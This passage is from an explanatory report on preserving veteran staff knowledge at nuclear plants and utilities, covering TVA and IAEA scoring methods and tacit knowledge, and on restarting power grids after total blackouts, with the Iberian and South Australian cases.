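They then multiply the two:

total risk = departure score × knowledge score

A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a written retention plan. At 16 to 19, managers should plan how and when to replace the person. At 10 to 15, they need only consider how they will fill the post in future, and at 1 to 9, they decide whether it needs filling. The scales have barely changed since *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) presented TVA's original version, except that the departure score now covers any departure, not just retirement.

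Multiplying the scores can delay action on the people whose knowledge matters most. Suppose only one operator at the hypothetical utility has ever restarted the plant by hand, and she will retire in 2029. In 2026 she scores 5 for knowledge and 3 for departure, for a total of 15, so her managers only need to look ahead. Her total reaches 20 in 2027, when she has at most three years left, but the method's estimate is that her successor needs three to five years of training. The IAEA partly corrects for this by advising a retention plan for anyone who scores 5 for knowledge, whatever their departure date.

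The scores also depend on managers' judgement. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, so it wants the whole management team to review the scores. Five colleagues may know everything an excellent operator knows, while a mediocre operator may be the only person who remembers how contractors rewired the pumps.

### From an interview to a plan

Managers next find out what the high-scoring employee knows. A trained interviewer asks a list of questions, such as what the employee would tell a replacement if they had only one day to brief them, and what they had to learn the hard way. The interviewer also asks where spare parts are, whom to call for a quick decision, and which sounds or readings seem to indicate a fault but are routine.

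TVA ranked the answers with a worksheet that Boyles reproduces. Each piece of knowledge gets a score of 1 (low), 3 (moderate) or 5 (high) for its importance, rarity and how hard it would be to recover, and the three scores are multiplied. At the hypothetical utility, the order in which to restart the pumps might score 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 if only one person knew it, while a supplier's telephone number might score 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.

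Managers then choose what to do about each item. They can have the expert write procedures or make videos, or have a successor shadow the expert and train on a simulator. They can also cross-train several colleagues or bring retired staff back as contractors. Boyles lists another option, "Engineer It Out", which means changing the equipment or the process so that nobody needs the knowledge. For example, the utility could replace an old valve that only one mechanic knows how to free. Such changes are often the most durable solution.

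The IAEA includes an example plan for a mechanical engineer at TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant. He was an expert in piping analysis and in T-Pipe, a piece of software that only Sequoyah used. He scored 5 for departure and 4 for knowledge, a total of 20. In November 2004 his supervisor wrote a plan with these steps:

1. Choose a replacement and train a second person as a backup.
2. Send the replacement on an outside course in piping analysis.
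3. Train the replacement on T-Pipe at work, and have him do a trial task under the engineer's direction.
4. Have the engineer build a reference library of handbooks, procedures and criteria by July 2005.
5. Have the replacement qualify, with the supervisor as mentor, by September 2005.

The supervisor estimated that a graduate engineer could become proficient in about six months but would need two years of on-the-job training to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan allowed ten months, although the replacement had already started cross-training when the supervisor wrote it. The replacement could therefore have qualified on schedule and still been too slow in an emergency.

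### What the evaluations measured

Managers should review the plans every year, and the IAEA suggests calling a programme successful if staff complete more than 80% of them. Its other suggested measures include the number of interviews, the number of experts at risk and the number of visits to the company's knowledge website. A plant could do well on all of these even if its new engineers still could not do the work. The IAEA concedes that "implementation is often a weak point".

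TVA's retention programme was still incomplete four years after it began, and the TVA Office of the Inspector General (2006) recommended that the company fully implement it. It also found that TVA hired far more experienced people than trainees, which fills vacancies quickly but does less to produce successors who know TVA's own plants. The TVA Office of the Inspector General (2018) later told one plant to identify and close gaps in its staff's knowledge of the digital control systems. That review didn't test the retention programme, but it shows that such gaps can persist in a company that has long looked for them.

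Other operators mostly report counts. The Czech company ČEZ identified about 80 experts with unique knowledge at each of its two nuclear plants. Five scientific organisations belonging to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, identified more than 300 such experts in a pilot project and produced nine multimedia training modules.

At Palo Verde in Arizona, the number of employees rated high risk fell from 36 in 2010 to 20 in 2013, out of more than 2,200. The programme may have helped reduce the number, but experts also drop off the list when they retire, whether or not anyone has learned their jobs. Palo Verde's performance improved over the same years, and an industry body rated it "excellent", though the plant was also changing its training more generally.

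Staff at South Ukraine Nuclear Power Plant concluded that the knowledge-retention programme mattered much more for the people who maintain the electrical and control systems than for control-room operators. The operators had detailed procedures, thorough training and reserve staff, while the maintenance staff had unclear procedures and some were the only experts on particular equipment. The plant identified 28 key experts among the 1,170 staff in its electrical and control-system departments. If other plants are similar, a utility preparing for manual fallback could concentrate on a small number of people, but many of them would be technicians whom an operators' drill might never involve.

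None of these four operators has published a test in which a successor did the expert's job unaided. Even in the Sequoyah plan, the departing engineer directed the trial task. The programmes may have worked very well, but a count of interviews isn't enough to establish that.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Some of what experts know may be impossible to write down, however good the interviewer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) tested this idea on nuclear weapons, which have an enormous archive. The United States had stopped testing them in 1992, and its experienced designers were getting older. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but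 qualified sense. A country that later wanted them would have to partly reinvent them, even if it still had all the documents.

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

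The Soviet Union and Britain took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States, which tested one in 1945, about three years after its project began. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale programme, even though Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took almost six years from its decision to build a bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These times suggest that having a design is not enough, since copying would otherwise probably be much quicker than inventing.

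The sociologist Harry Collins had found a similar pattern among British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He reported in 1974 that none had succeeded using written information alone, although details of the laser were already in print. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. This is close to the test that retention programmes lack, of whether people can do the work with the documents but without the expert.

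One of several good objections to the argument about nuclear weapons is that bomb programmes can be slow for reasons unrelated to skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. Britain spent years building reactors to make its plutonium, so its slow progress is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it first appears.

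An American experiment also suggests that some expert knowledge can be rebuilt without the experts. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never built it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing and assembly, which may depend on a lot of tacit skill. The United States later had difficulty re-creating Fogbank, a warhead material, which suggests that the ability to make something can be harder to recover than the ability to design it.

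A third objection is that people have reasons to exaggerate or play down tacit knowledge. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, acknowledges that its content and importance are always open to debate, and that people tend to take the side that suits their interests. Weapons designers who wanted to resume testing could argue that a new generation couldn't learn the job without it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse, so supporters of disarmament also have a reason to hope that MacKenzie and Spinardi are right. At a water plant, a retiring mechanic who hopes to return as a consultant has a reason to say that nobody could learn his job from a manual.

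When nuclear testing ended, the weapons laboratories turned to training designers on computer simulations. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to prepare a new generation to maintain devices they cannot test, while working out how to use test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. The United States still says it can maintain its nuclear arsenal without tests, but without a test, nobody has direct proof that the new designers are as good as the old ones. A water utility has a much easier problem, because a successor can run the real plant for a day while the expert watches.

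### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, use "tacit" both for knowledge that people haven't put into words and for knowledge that they "perhaps cannot". The difference matters greatly for a retention programme. A mechanic may never have told anyone that a certain pump trips every spring when the river is muddy, but he could explain it in a sentence. Much of the knowledge covered by the IAEA's interview questions is of this kind, and a good interviewer can capture it cheaply.

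The mechanic's ability to hear that a bearing is failing is harder to preserve, but a recording of the sound with his comments would help his successor more than a written description. The hardest part to preserve is probably judgement under pressure, such as deciding which of two alarms to ignore. The Sequoyah supervisor estimated that basic proficiency would take about six of the 24 months of training, and that learning to answer urgent questions quickly would take the other 18. One supervisor's estimate for one job is weak evidence, but it suggests that a successor trained with documents and a short course could manage routine work but struggle with urgent problems.

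Experts may also not realise what they know. The IAEA notes that some critical steps become so ingrained that the expert no longer recognises them as critical. An interviewer can't ask about a step that neither of them has thought of. Someone who shadows the expert for a month is more likely to notice it, and someone who tries the job and gets stuck is even more likely to.

### AI systems that search records and question experts

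Large language models have made old records much easier to use. In late 2024, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric began installing an AI search tool called Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant. Staff can ask it questions about the plant's documents in ordinary language. A plant executive estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching through databases, records and procedures. This estimate shows how much time the tool might save, but not whether it helps staff do work they couldn't do before.

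Other systems try to reproduce an expert's diagnosis. In April 2025, the Japanese companies Hitachi and Daikin began a trial of an AI agent that uses drawings and maintenance records to suggest causes and remedies for faults in factory equipment. By the companies' own figures, it answered within ten seconds with at least 90% accuracy in earlier tests. However, diagnosing a factory fault with good records is easier than restarting a dead plant when nobody has done so in twenty years. Deloitte expects that many utilities may start to rely on AI assistants trained on manuals, according to California Insider's *AI Can't Climb a Utility Pole*.

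An AI system could also interview people before they leave. During a mechanic's last two years, it could talk to him for ten minutes after every repair and ask about anything that contradicted the plant's records. A human interviewer would cost too much for this. There is little evidence on how well such interviews work. In 2025, Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues had an AI agent question simulated employees to piece together information scattered around a company, and it recovered about 95% of it. But everything those employees knew was already in words. The result supports using AI to collect knowledge that hasn't been written down, but it doesn't show whether AI can collect knowledge that people can't put into words.

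Search tools are also least helpful where the records are worst. At South Ukraine, the key experts worked in departments whose procedures were unclear, so a search tool there would have found little. It might still produce a fluent but wrong answer based on a similar pump at another plant. An experienced technician would probably notice the mistake, but a successor who had never done the job might not.

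### When the store fails with the plant

If the veterans' knowledge is stored in an AI system that runs on the same vendor's servers as the hypothetical utility's agents, an outage of those servers would leave operators without both the agents and the instructions for managing without them. A utility could easily overlook this common-mode failure because the knowledge store would work normally until the outage.

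Supporters of AI stores can reply that the utility could keep a copy on site. Diablo Canyon's tool runs on computers at the plant, without an outside cloud service. A smaller utility could put its documents and an openly available model on a few laptops, and no vendor could withdraw that model. This answers part of the objection, since the technology exists and its cost would be tiny compared with the wages of a standby crew.

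A local server still needs electricity, a working network and someone who can log in. During a restart the plant may have none of these, so the laptops need charged batteries and the most important pages should also be on paper. NERC's restoration standard already requires grid companies to keep copies of their restoration plan in their main and backup control rooms.

Somebody also has to keep the offline copy up to date. If contractors replace the valves and nobody updates the copy, operators who trust it could be worse off than if they had none. The IAEA also warns that storage media fail, and that the hardware and software needed to read them disappear. Staff could check for both problems by disconnecting a laptop from the network twice a year and following its instructions on the real equipment.

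### A test without the expert

The simplest test of a retention programme is to have the successor do the expert's hardest tasks without help, ideally about a year before the expert retires. The expert watches and can stop anything dangerous, but gives no advice. Whenever the successor gets stuck, they have found a gap that the expert still has time to fill. The successor repeats the test a year after the expert has left, on faults they haven't seen before.

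A utility could calculate how much of the expert's ability it had kept:

share kept = (successor's score − novice's score) ÷ (expert's score − novice's score)

The novice is a qualified newcomer who has had no help from the programme. Suppose that the expert completes 90% of the steps in a restart correctly, the novice 20% and the successor 55%. The programme has then kept half of the difference between the expert and the novice (35 ÷ 70). The novice's score is needed because a successor might score 55% on a task that any trained engineer could half complete without the programme.

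Finding the best methods would take more people, and each plant has only a few experts, all with different specialities. Researchers could therefore randomise tasks instead of people. Each expert would list 20 critical tasks. For a random half, the successor would get only the documents and the AI store. For the other half, the successor would also spend time working beside the expert. The successor would then attempt all 20 tasks, scored by graders who didn't know how the successor had learned each one. With 30 experts from several plants, researchers would have 600 attempts to compare.

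If successors did equally well on both halves, the case for storing expertise in documents and software would be much stronger. If they did much worse on the tasks they had learned only from stored material, utilities would have to hire successors years before their experts leave. Some tests should take place with the network disconnected and the main AI system switched off, because that is when the hypothetical utility's six operators would need the knowledge.

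## How a power grid is restarted after a total blackout

Restarting a power grid depends heavily on restoration knowledge because most of the people who would have to do it have only ever practised. The main difficulty is that most power stations need electricity before they can generate any. A coal-fired station has to run pumps, fans and coal mills that typically use 5 to 10% of its output, so a 500-megawatt unit may need 25 to 50 megawatts from an outside source before it can supply any customers.

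Wind, solar and battery plants have a different problem because they are inverter-based resources, which connect to the grid through power electronics instead of a rotating generator. Most of their inverters are "grid-following", meaning they measure the alternating voltage on the grid and feed in current to match it. They can't do this on a dead grid because there is no voltage to measure.

### Starting the first unit

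A black start begins with a small unit that can start by itself, such as a diesel generator with a battery. A hydro station needs little more than a way to open its water gates and a battery to magnetise its rotor, while a gas turbine usually needs a diesel generator to bring it up to speed. *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025), by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that Portugal used one hydro station and one gas-fired station for its black start in April 2025.

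Before operators connect the unit to the grid, they open the circuit breakers around its intended route. Otherwise the load from every customer still attached would stall the unit. They also have to judge whether the route is safe. The fault that caused the blackout may still be there, or a repair crew may be working on a line that everyone believes is dead. A control-room screen may also show a breaker's last known position instead of its present one.

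### Sending power along an empty line

The unit then energises its cranking path towards a larger station, and the main danger is excessive voltage, as in Spain before the Iberian blackout. During a restart the lines carry almost no current, so nearly all the reactive power they produce is surplus. Engineers call it charging power:

charging power = 2πf × C × V²

Here f is the frequency, C is the line's total capacitance and V is its voltage. A rotating generator absorbs the surplus by weakening its own magnetic field. If the surplus is too large, the generator can no longer control the voltage, which rises until equipment fails or protective relays disconnect it.

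Suppose operators need to energise 100 km of line from a hydro unit rated at 50 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure that covers real and reactive power together. Grogan and Badrzadeh (2025), in *Topic 5 Stage 4 Restoration and Black Start*, a study for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, give typical charging power for that distance as 14 megavars at 220 kilovolts, 40 at 330 and 101 at 500. Scaling the two larger figures by the square of the voltage gives 59 to 65 megavars at 400 kilovolts, which is more than the unit's 50 MVA rating.

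In the simulations, a 100 MVA gas turbine could absorb about 30 megavars of reactive power, so a 50 MVA unit might absorb 15. A hydro unit's limit could be somewhat different, but by this estimate it could just handle the 220-kilovolt line. The 400-kilovolt line produces four times as much reactive power as the unit can absorb, and more than the unit's entire rating, so even a skilled operator could not make the unit handle it.

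Operators can reduce the charging power by starting at a slightly lower voltage. *AR-PST Topic 5 Stage 5 Restoration and Black Start* (Grogan, Badrzadeh and Modi, 2026) recommends 92 to 95% of normal. At 95%, the 400-kilovolt line would still produce about 54 megavars, so the operators would have to connect a shunt reactor of about 50 megavars first, start several more hydro units, or take the 220-kilovolt route. Someone who knew only the map might choose the 400-kilovolt line because it was the most direct.

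The voltage is also higher at the line's open end than where the power enters. The difference is less than 1% over 100 km but about 5% over 300 km, so operators need readings from the far end too.

### Transformers and large motors

A transformer's iron core can stay magnetised after a blackout. If a breaker closes at the wrong point in the voltage cycle, the new magnetism adds to what was left, and the transformer draws a large, distorted surge called inrush current. This can lower the voltage on a weak network. It also resembles a fault inside the transformer, because current flows in but not out. Protective relays use the distortion to distinguish inrush from a fault, but they can still disconnect a healthy transformer.

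Grogan and Badrzadeh simulated this danger with a 100 MVA gas turbine and a 100 MVA battery. Each had to energise a 220 kV line and then a transformer at its far end, at the worst moment in the AC cycle.

| Length of line | Largest transformer the gas turbine energised | Largest transformer the battery energised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 300 MVA | 800 MVA |
| 50 km | 200 MVA | 800 MVA |
| 100 km | 200 MVA | 800 MVA |
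| 150 km | 100 MVA | 800 MVA |
| 200 km | 50 MVA | 800 MVA |
| 250 km | None | None |

The largest transformer Grogan and Badrzadeh tried was 800 MVA, so the battery's limit may be higher. They suggest that the inverter's strict current limit restrains the inrush. But the battery got no further along the line than the gas turbine, because both failed when the charging power reached 35 megavars. A 50 MVA battery would probably do no better than the hydro unit on the 400-kilovolt line.

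Energising a transformer can also start a resonance, in which the network amplifies a disturbance at its natural frequency. In one simulation by Grogan and colleagues, two transformers and the line between them resonated at about 16 hertz, and the voltage swings grew until everything disconnected. Connecting a large filter damped the resonance but added about 100 megavars of reactive power for the battery to absorb. With one type of battery control, the restart then failed on a later line if the filter stayed connected, but succeeded if it was removed once the transformer had settled. An operator couldn't work out that sequence from a control-room screen, so someone has to find it by simulation beforehand and write it into the plan.

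When power reaches the larger station, staff start its pumps and fans one at a time, because a big motor can briefly draw about six times its normal current as it starts. They also have to decide which machines can wait. Starting the machines too quickly could stall the small unit, but a steam station that cools for too long takes much longer to restart.

### Reconnecting customers

A large steam unit usually can't run steadily below a minimum output, often about a third of its capacity, so operators soon need customers to use its power. But every block of customers they reconnect takes energy from the spinning rotors until the turbines catch up. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls:

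initial fall in hertz per second = f × P ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the new load in megawatts and S is the combined rating of the connected generators in MVA. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotors could supply the generators' full rated output.

These examples assume a frequency of 50 hertz and an H of 3 seconds. If the 50 MVA hydro unit is the only generator on its island, reconnecting a 5-megawatt block makes the frequency initially fall by about 0.8 hertz per second. A 30-megawatt block makes it fall by 5 hertz per second, and relays would probably disconnect the unit before more water could reach its turbine. Once the island has 500 MVA of generators, the same 30-megawatt block makes the frequency initially fall by only 0.5 hertz per second. According to INESC TEC, Portugal's operators similarly increased their blocks from about 5 megawatts to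 10 and then 30. Reconnecting customers too fast can cause another collapse, as it did during that restart.

Operators also have to estimate how much each block will draw. On an ordinary day, only some of a town's fridges, heaters and air conditioners are running at any moment. After several hours without power, nearly all of them start together when it returns. A district that normally draws 5 megawatts might draw 10 for half an hour or more, an effect engineers call cold-load pickup. Demand from the day before is therefore a poor guide, and operators have to allow for the weather and the length of the outage.

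Rooftop solar panels can have the opposite effect. They typically start generating a few minutes after the power returns, which reduces the load that operators have just balanced. Grogan and Badrzadeh report discussions in Australia about delaying a restart until dark to avoid this. In their simulations, a battery leading the restart handled changes in rooftop output well. But once the panels' capacity exceeded 80% of the battery's, the panels' inverters had trouble tracking the voltage, which didn't happen when a rotating generator led the restart.

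### Joining the islands

Operators often build several islands at once, so that one failure doesn't end the restart. To join two islands, operators have to match the islands' voltage and frequency, then close the breaker when both are at nearly the same point in the cycle. If the breaker closes while the islands are far out of step, the surge of current can damage generator shafts. A relay normally blocks the breaker until the match is close enough, but someone may still have to adjust the generators.

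Connecting a single machine requires the same matching. In one simulation by Grogan and colleagues, an island was running at 49.95 hertz when they tried to connect a large spinning machine set for 50 hertz. The relay kept the breaker open until they lowered the machine's target speed from 3,000 to 2,997 revolutions per minute. An operator who kept the usual setting could have waited a long time without understanding why the breaker stayed open.

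If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can also connect to it. A large live grid holds the frequency steady, which lets them reconnect bigger blocks of customers and gives more stations the power they need to start.

### What closing large generators removes

Grogan and colleagues cite a forecast that more than 12 gigawatts of rotating generators on eastern Australia's main grid will retire by 2034. When such generators close, the grid loses spinning mass that slows changes in frequency and machines that can absorb reactive power. It may also lose days' worth of stored fuel and a crew who know the local network. A large station can matter to a restart even if it can't start itself, because it is often the end point of a cranking path, the route that carries startup power from a small self-starting unit. If the large station closes, the small unit needs a different one to supply.

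Rotating generators supply several times their normal current during a short circuit, and many relays use this surge to detect a fault. Inverters limit their current to protect their electronics, often to little more than normal, so a relay designed for rotating generators might not detect a damaged line.

Grogan and Badrzadeh estimate that a grid could keep its restart capability by replacing each closing generator with grid-forming inverters of 35 to 40% of its capacity. A grid-forming inverter sets voltage and frequency itself, so it can in principle energise a dead network. The percentage is close to what the transformer results would suggest, since the gas turbine energised a nearby transformer three times its own rating and the battery energised one eight times its own (3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%). It measures how much equipment a source can energise, not how long the source could then supply customers,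 which depends on the turbine's fuel or the battery's charge.

### What inverters can do in simulation

Grogan and colleagues modelled a whole renewable energy zone, an area where many wind, solar and battery plants share a connection to the main grid. They based the model loosely on a zone under development in New South Wales. Their software calculated the voltage and current waves in fine detail. They left the relays switched on, so a bad step could end the restart.

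A single 400 MVA grid-forming battery energised a route through the zone to its connection with the main grid. From there, it could energise another 50 km of 500-kilovolt line and a 1,500 MVA transformer at the end. It couldn't energise 100 km of line because it couldn't absorb enough charging power. With about 1,700 MVA of batteries, wind and solar running, the zone could reach 200 km, but only with a 250 MVA transformer. Remote zones may therefore be too far from the stations or customers that most need them.

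The battery's limited energy was less of a problem than critics had expected. In a simple example with two plants, energising the route and waiting for one to three hours used 2.4 to 7.1% of a 400-megawatt-hour battery's capacity. Operators normally keep such a battery above 10%, or 40 megawatt-hours. But supplying customers can take far more energy than waiting. That reserve would supply a 5-megawatt block of customers for eight hours, or 100 megawatts for only 24 minutes.

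The battery would therefore soon need wind or solar plants to recharge it. The researchers made the output of these plants jump by as much as 80%, far more abruptly than real weather would, and the island stayed stable without a central controller. The plants' total output had to stay below what the battery could absorb. Two islands with different types of battery control also joined successfully, although their shared frequency averaged 50.6 hertz and varied by about 0.4 hertz either way. A correction brought the average back to 50 hertz but left one battery carrying more of the load.

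Inverters could also support older units before replacing them. When Grogan and colleagues connected the partly running zone to a 250 MVA gas turbine that was restoring customers, voltage and frequency varied less than with the turbine alone. Operators could gain experience cautiously this way, because the turbine could keep running if they had to disconnect the zone.

In CSIRO's *Topic 5* (2025), an interim report, a separate team from three universities argues that earlier studies treated the battery as an unlimited, constant source of direct current. The team also modelled the electronics between the battery and the inverter, and found that the inverter needed to supply at least 1.2 times its rated current to cope with large disturbances. Joining an island to a weak grid could push the inverter to its current limit and risk disconnecting it. The islands in the larger study may therefore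 have joined smoothly partly because of how that study modelled the batteries.

The same team simulated three small inverters starting one after another on a test network published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The inverters stayed synchronized and joined the main grid, and the frequency settled in about a second. But the network ran at 400 volts and the inverters could supply perhaps a few dozen homes, so the result is weak evidence about 400-kilovolt lines. The team planned to extend the work to a high-voltage network.

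The relays are the largest remaining uncertainty. Grogan and Badrzadeh tested whether relays on three lines would disconnect only for the faults they were meant to detect. The relays passed all 12 checks with the battery and 11 with the gas turbine. These results are encouraging, but the study used software models, and manufacturers use their own fault-detection methods in real relays. In December 2025, CSIRO's university team was still waiting to test the full battery model with physical hardware.

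### Which steps automation could take over

Machines already do the fastest parts of a black start. Automatic controls hold a generator's speed and voltage, relays check that two islands match before they are connected, and control-room staff can operate most large breakers remotely. Software could also calculate the charging power of each route, warn of resonances and suggest which block of customers to reconnect next.

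Checking takes up most of the time. Grogan and colleagues used estimates from people who had worked in control rooms, of about five minutes to energise a line and about ten to energise a transformer. The breaker closes in less than a second, and an operator spends the rest of the time confirming its position, agreeing the step with the equipment's owner, recording it and waiting for the voltage to settle. At this pace, the battery would take 17 to 45 minutes to reach the edge of the zone. Restarting several of the zone's plants as well could take up to three hours.

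After a blackout, the readings that software would need to shorten these checks may be unreliable. A phone call to someone at the substation can reveal a damaged breaker that the screen shows as working. Phone calls also matter because several companies usually own parts of the route, and each has to agree that its section is safe to energise.

Field crews are hardest to replace where remote control has failed. They may have to operate breakers by hand, reset relays that lock after a fault or inspect a transformer before anyone energises it. Grogan and colleagues give no timings for a restart without remote control, because too much would depend on people getting to the sites. They also estimate that if the backup supply for a wind, solar or battery plant's controls lasts only an hour, a longer blackout could delay the plant's restart by seven hours or even days, because staff would have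 to go there.

AI could eventually coordinate the islands, but there is little evidence for this yet. As of December 2025, the university team had not started studying it but planned to in 2026. INESC TEC notes that severe blackouts are too rare to provide much training data and can unfold faster than some AI systems can respond. Speed matters less in a restart, where steps are minutes apart. Simulated blackouts could provide more training data, but an AI trained on them would also learn the simulator's errors.

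### A field test of inverters

The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the eastern grid, has asked for real trials of inverter-based black start. Network owners are wary because a failed test could destroy a transformer that would take a long time to replace. One owner suggested using a transformer near the end of its life, with a replacement already on order. Grogan and colleagues' test plan also calls for live monitoring, rehearsals with everyone involved and an agreed way to return the network to a safe state. Suitable monitors cost less than 15,000 Australian dollars each, and getting the equipment should be easier than finding a time when a section of the grid can be out of service. Texas is one of the few places where the grid operator regularly tests energising lines, supplying customers and starting the next power station.

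A decisive trial would use a grid-forming battery for every stage of a restart. Starting at its normal minimum charge, the battery would energise a real cranking path and a large transformer, start another station's motors and supply customers who had been without power for several hours. It would then join a second island. Engineers would also create a controlled fault to see whether the existing relays disconnected the right line. They would repeat the test on the same route with an older hydro or gas unit to compare the two directly.

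One successful test would be little evidence of reliability. Engineers would need 30 independent tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 10%, and about 150 to show that it was below 2%, the rate Britain's grid operator assumes for its generating sets. No grid could arrange that many full tests soon, so operators would have to combine a few full tests at different sites with many smaller tests that repeat the riskiest steps.

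An ordinary control-room shift should run some of the full tests, with the usual field crews and without the engineers who designed the battery's controls. Remote control of one substation should also be switched off without warning, so a crew has to find the right breaker and operate it by hand.

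## How black starts have gone in practice

A real blackout tests a restart plan more severely than any trial that network owners would agree to. Recent blackouts suggest that the plans usually work, but individual black-start units fail much more often than planners assume. Spain, Portugal and South Australia each restored power to most customers within a day, even though some of the units they relied on didn't start. Texas avoided a total blackout in 2021, but the cold that nearly caused one also disabled many of its black-start units. None of these failures is clearly due to lost human skill, although the official inquiries weren't designed to look for it.

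### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

An uncontrolled rise in voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain first took power from France and Morocco and later added black starts at some of its own stations. Portugal began with black starts at two stations and connected to Spain later.

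Spain quickly received help from abroad. French power energised the Hernani substation, near the border, at 12:43, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). The link to Morocco was live again at 13:04 and a second French connection at 13:35, according to a chronology ENTSO-E released that May. By then, several Spanish hydro stations had begun black starts. By 15:30, Spain had eight electrical islands running and could partly reconnect to the European grid, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, citing the expert panel's first report.

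Portugal had only two stations under contract for a black start, the hydro station at Castelo do Bode and the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro, near Porto. After some failed attempts, the two stations succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E's chronology, so Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first working island. Power arrived from Spain at 18:36, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Portugal carried out a real black start, but worked without outside help for less than two and a half hours after its first success.

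Operators finished restoring the transmission grid in Portugal at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and in Spain at 04:00, after about 15½ hours. Some customers waited longer, though Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. The Spanish government's inquiry covers the restoration until 14:36, 26 hours after the blackout.

### What went wrong during the restart

Besides the failed starts, certain lines disconnected repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest, and operators had to rebuild some islands, according to Lusa. Science Media Centre Spain, summarizing the panel's final report, describes the restoration plan as effective but notes trouble starting specific units and keeping some areas stable. The panel credited the recovery times partly to comprehensive restoration procedures, according to pv Europe. The plan could have been effective overall despite these problems,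 since operators were building several islands at once.

These accounts don't explain why each start failed, and commercial confidentiality makes it harder to find out. The Spanish government's inquiry depended on information companies gave voluntarily. It asked 67 of them for permission to publish their data. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission. The inquiry therefore gives details of specific plants and companies only where it considers them essential. ENTSO-E also had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies.

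This secrecy makes it harder for other grid operators to know what to fix. They would want to check any similar batteries if a black-start unit failed because its battery was flat, but retrain their staff if it failed because someone opened the wrong valve.

Communications were also a weak point. Mobile phone networks in both countries deteriorated during the afternoon as the batteries at their masts ran down. Grid companies have private networks, but they also need to reach power stations, local network companies and field crews. A crew that can't confirm a breaker's position by phone has to wait or drive to the substation. These delays can compound because the batteries that run a substation's controls are also draining.

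### New tests and more black-start stations

The panel's final report made 21 recommendations. According to Digital Substation, it called for black-start tests every three years and a test after any significant change to a unit's protection or automatic voltage regulator, the device that adjusts a generator's magnetic field.

An EU regulation from 2017 already required the three-yearly tests and 24-hour voice links that the panel called for. Restating these requirements will help only if companies were neglecting them or the tests were too easy.

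Testing after a change is probably the more valuable part of the recommendation. Suppose a unit passes its test in January and an engineer adjusts a relay in March to protect the generator better during normal operation. The new setting might disconnect the unit when it energises an empty line. If tests happen only every three years, the problem might go unnoticed for almost three years.

Portugal also decided to double the number of black-start stations from two to four, adding the hydro stations at Baixo Sabor and Alqueva under contracts due to start in January 2026. If each station had an independent one in three chance of failing, both of the original stations would fail about 11% of the time, but all four would fail only about 1% of the time. A 5% chance of a shared cause stopping every station, such as a telephone failure, would raise the figure for four stations to about 6%. Extra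 stations therefore help most if they differ in design and location and don't depend on the same communications.

### South Australia, September 2016

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, a storm brought down transmission lines in South Australia. Wind farms reduced their output, the link to neighbouring Victoria overloaded and disconnected, and the whole state lost power. The national grid operator, AEMO, had contracts with two gas-fired stations, Quarantine and Mintaro, to help restart the system. Both had passed a test earlier that year, according to AEMO's preliminary report (2016), but both had faults when they were needed.

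Quarantine was supposed to send power to Torrens Island, a much larger station. Quarantine had a small turbine that could start by itself and then supply a larger one. The usual explanation for the failure is that the small turbine started, but staff then used a different switching sequence from the one in the test, which tripped a circuit breaker when they tried to energise the larger turbine's transformer. If so, the test had shown that the equipment could do the job but not that the procedure for a real blackout would work.

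A diesel generator at Mintaro reportedly developed an electrical fault soon after it started. It didn't delay the restart, because AEMO didn't call on Mintaro and would not have done so, according to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER). But it left the state without its second contracted source.

Operators used power from Victoria instead. According to AEMO, they began reconnecting customers within three hours and had restored all the load they could, about 80 to 90%, within another five. Customers in parts of the north had to wait for transmission supply to return. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's later finding that Torrens Island would probably have had clearance to restart about an hour earlier if Quarantine had worked. This was a short delay, but it would have been far longer if Victoria had also been without power.

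If the 2% failure rate assumed in Britain's restoration model applied to Quarantine and Mintaro, and their failures were independent, both would fail in about one blackout in 2,500. One event isn't enough to estimate the true rate, and people remember this blackout partly because the units failed. Still, it's likely that either the true rate was well above 2% or the failures weren't independent.

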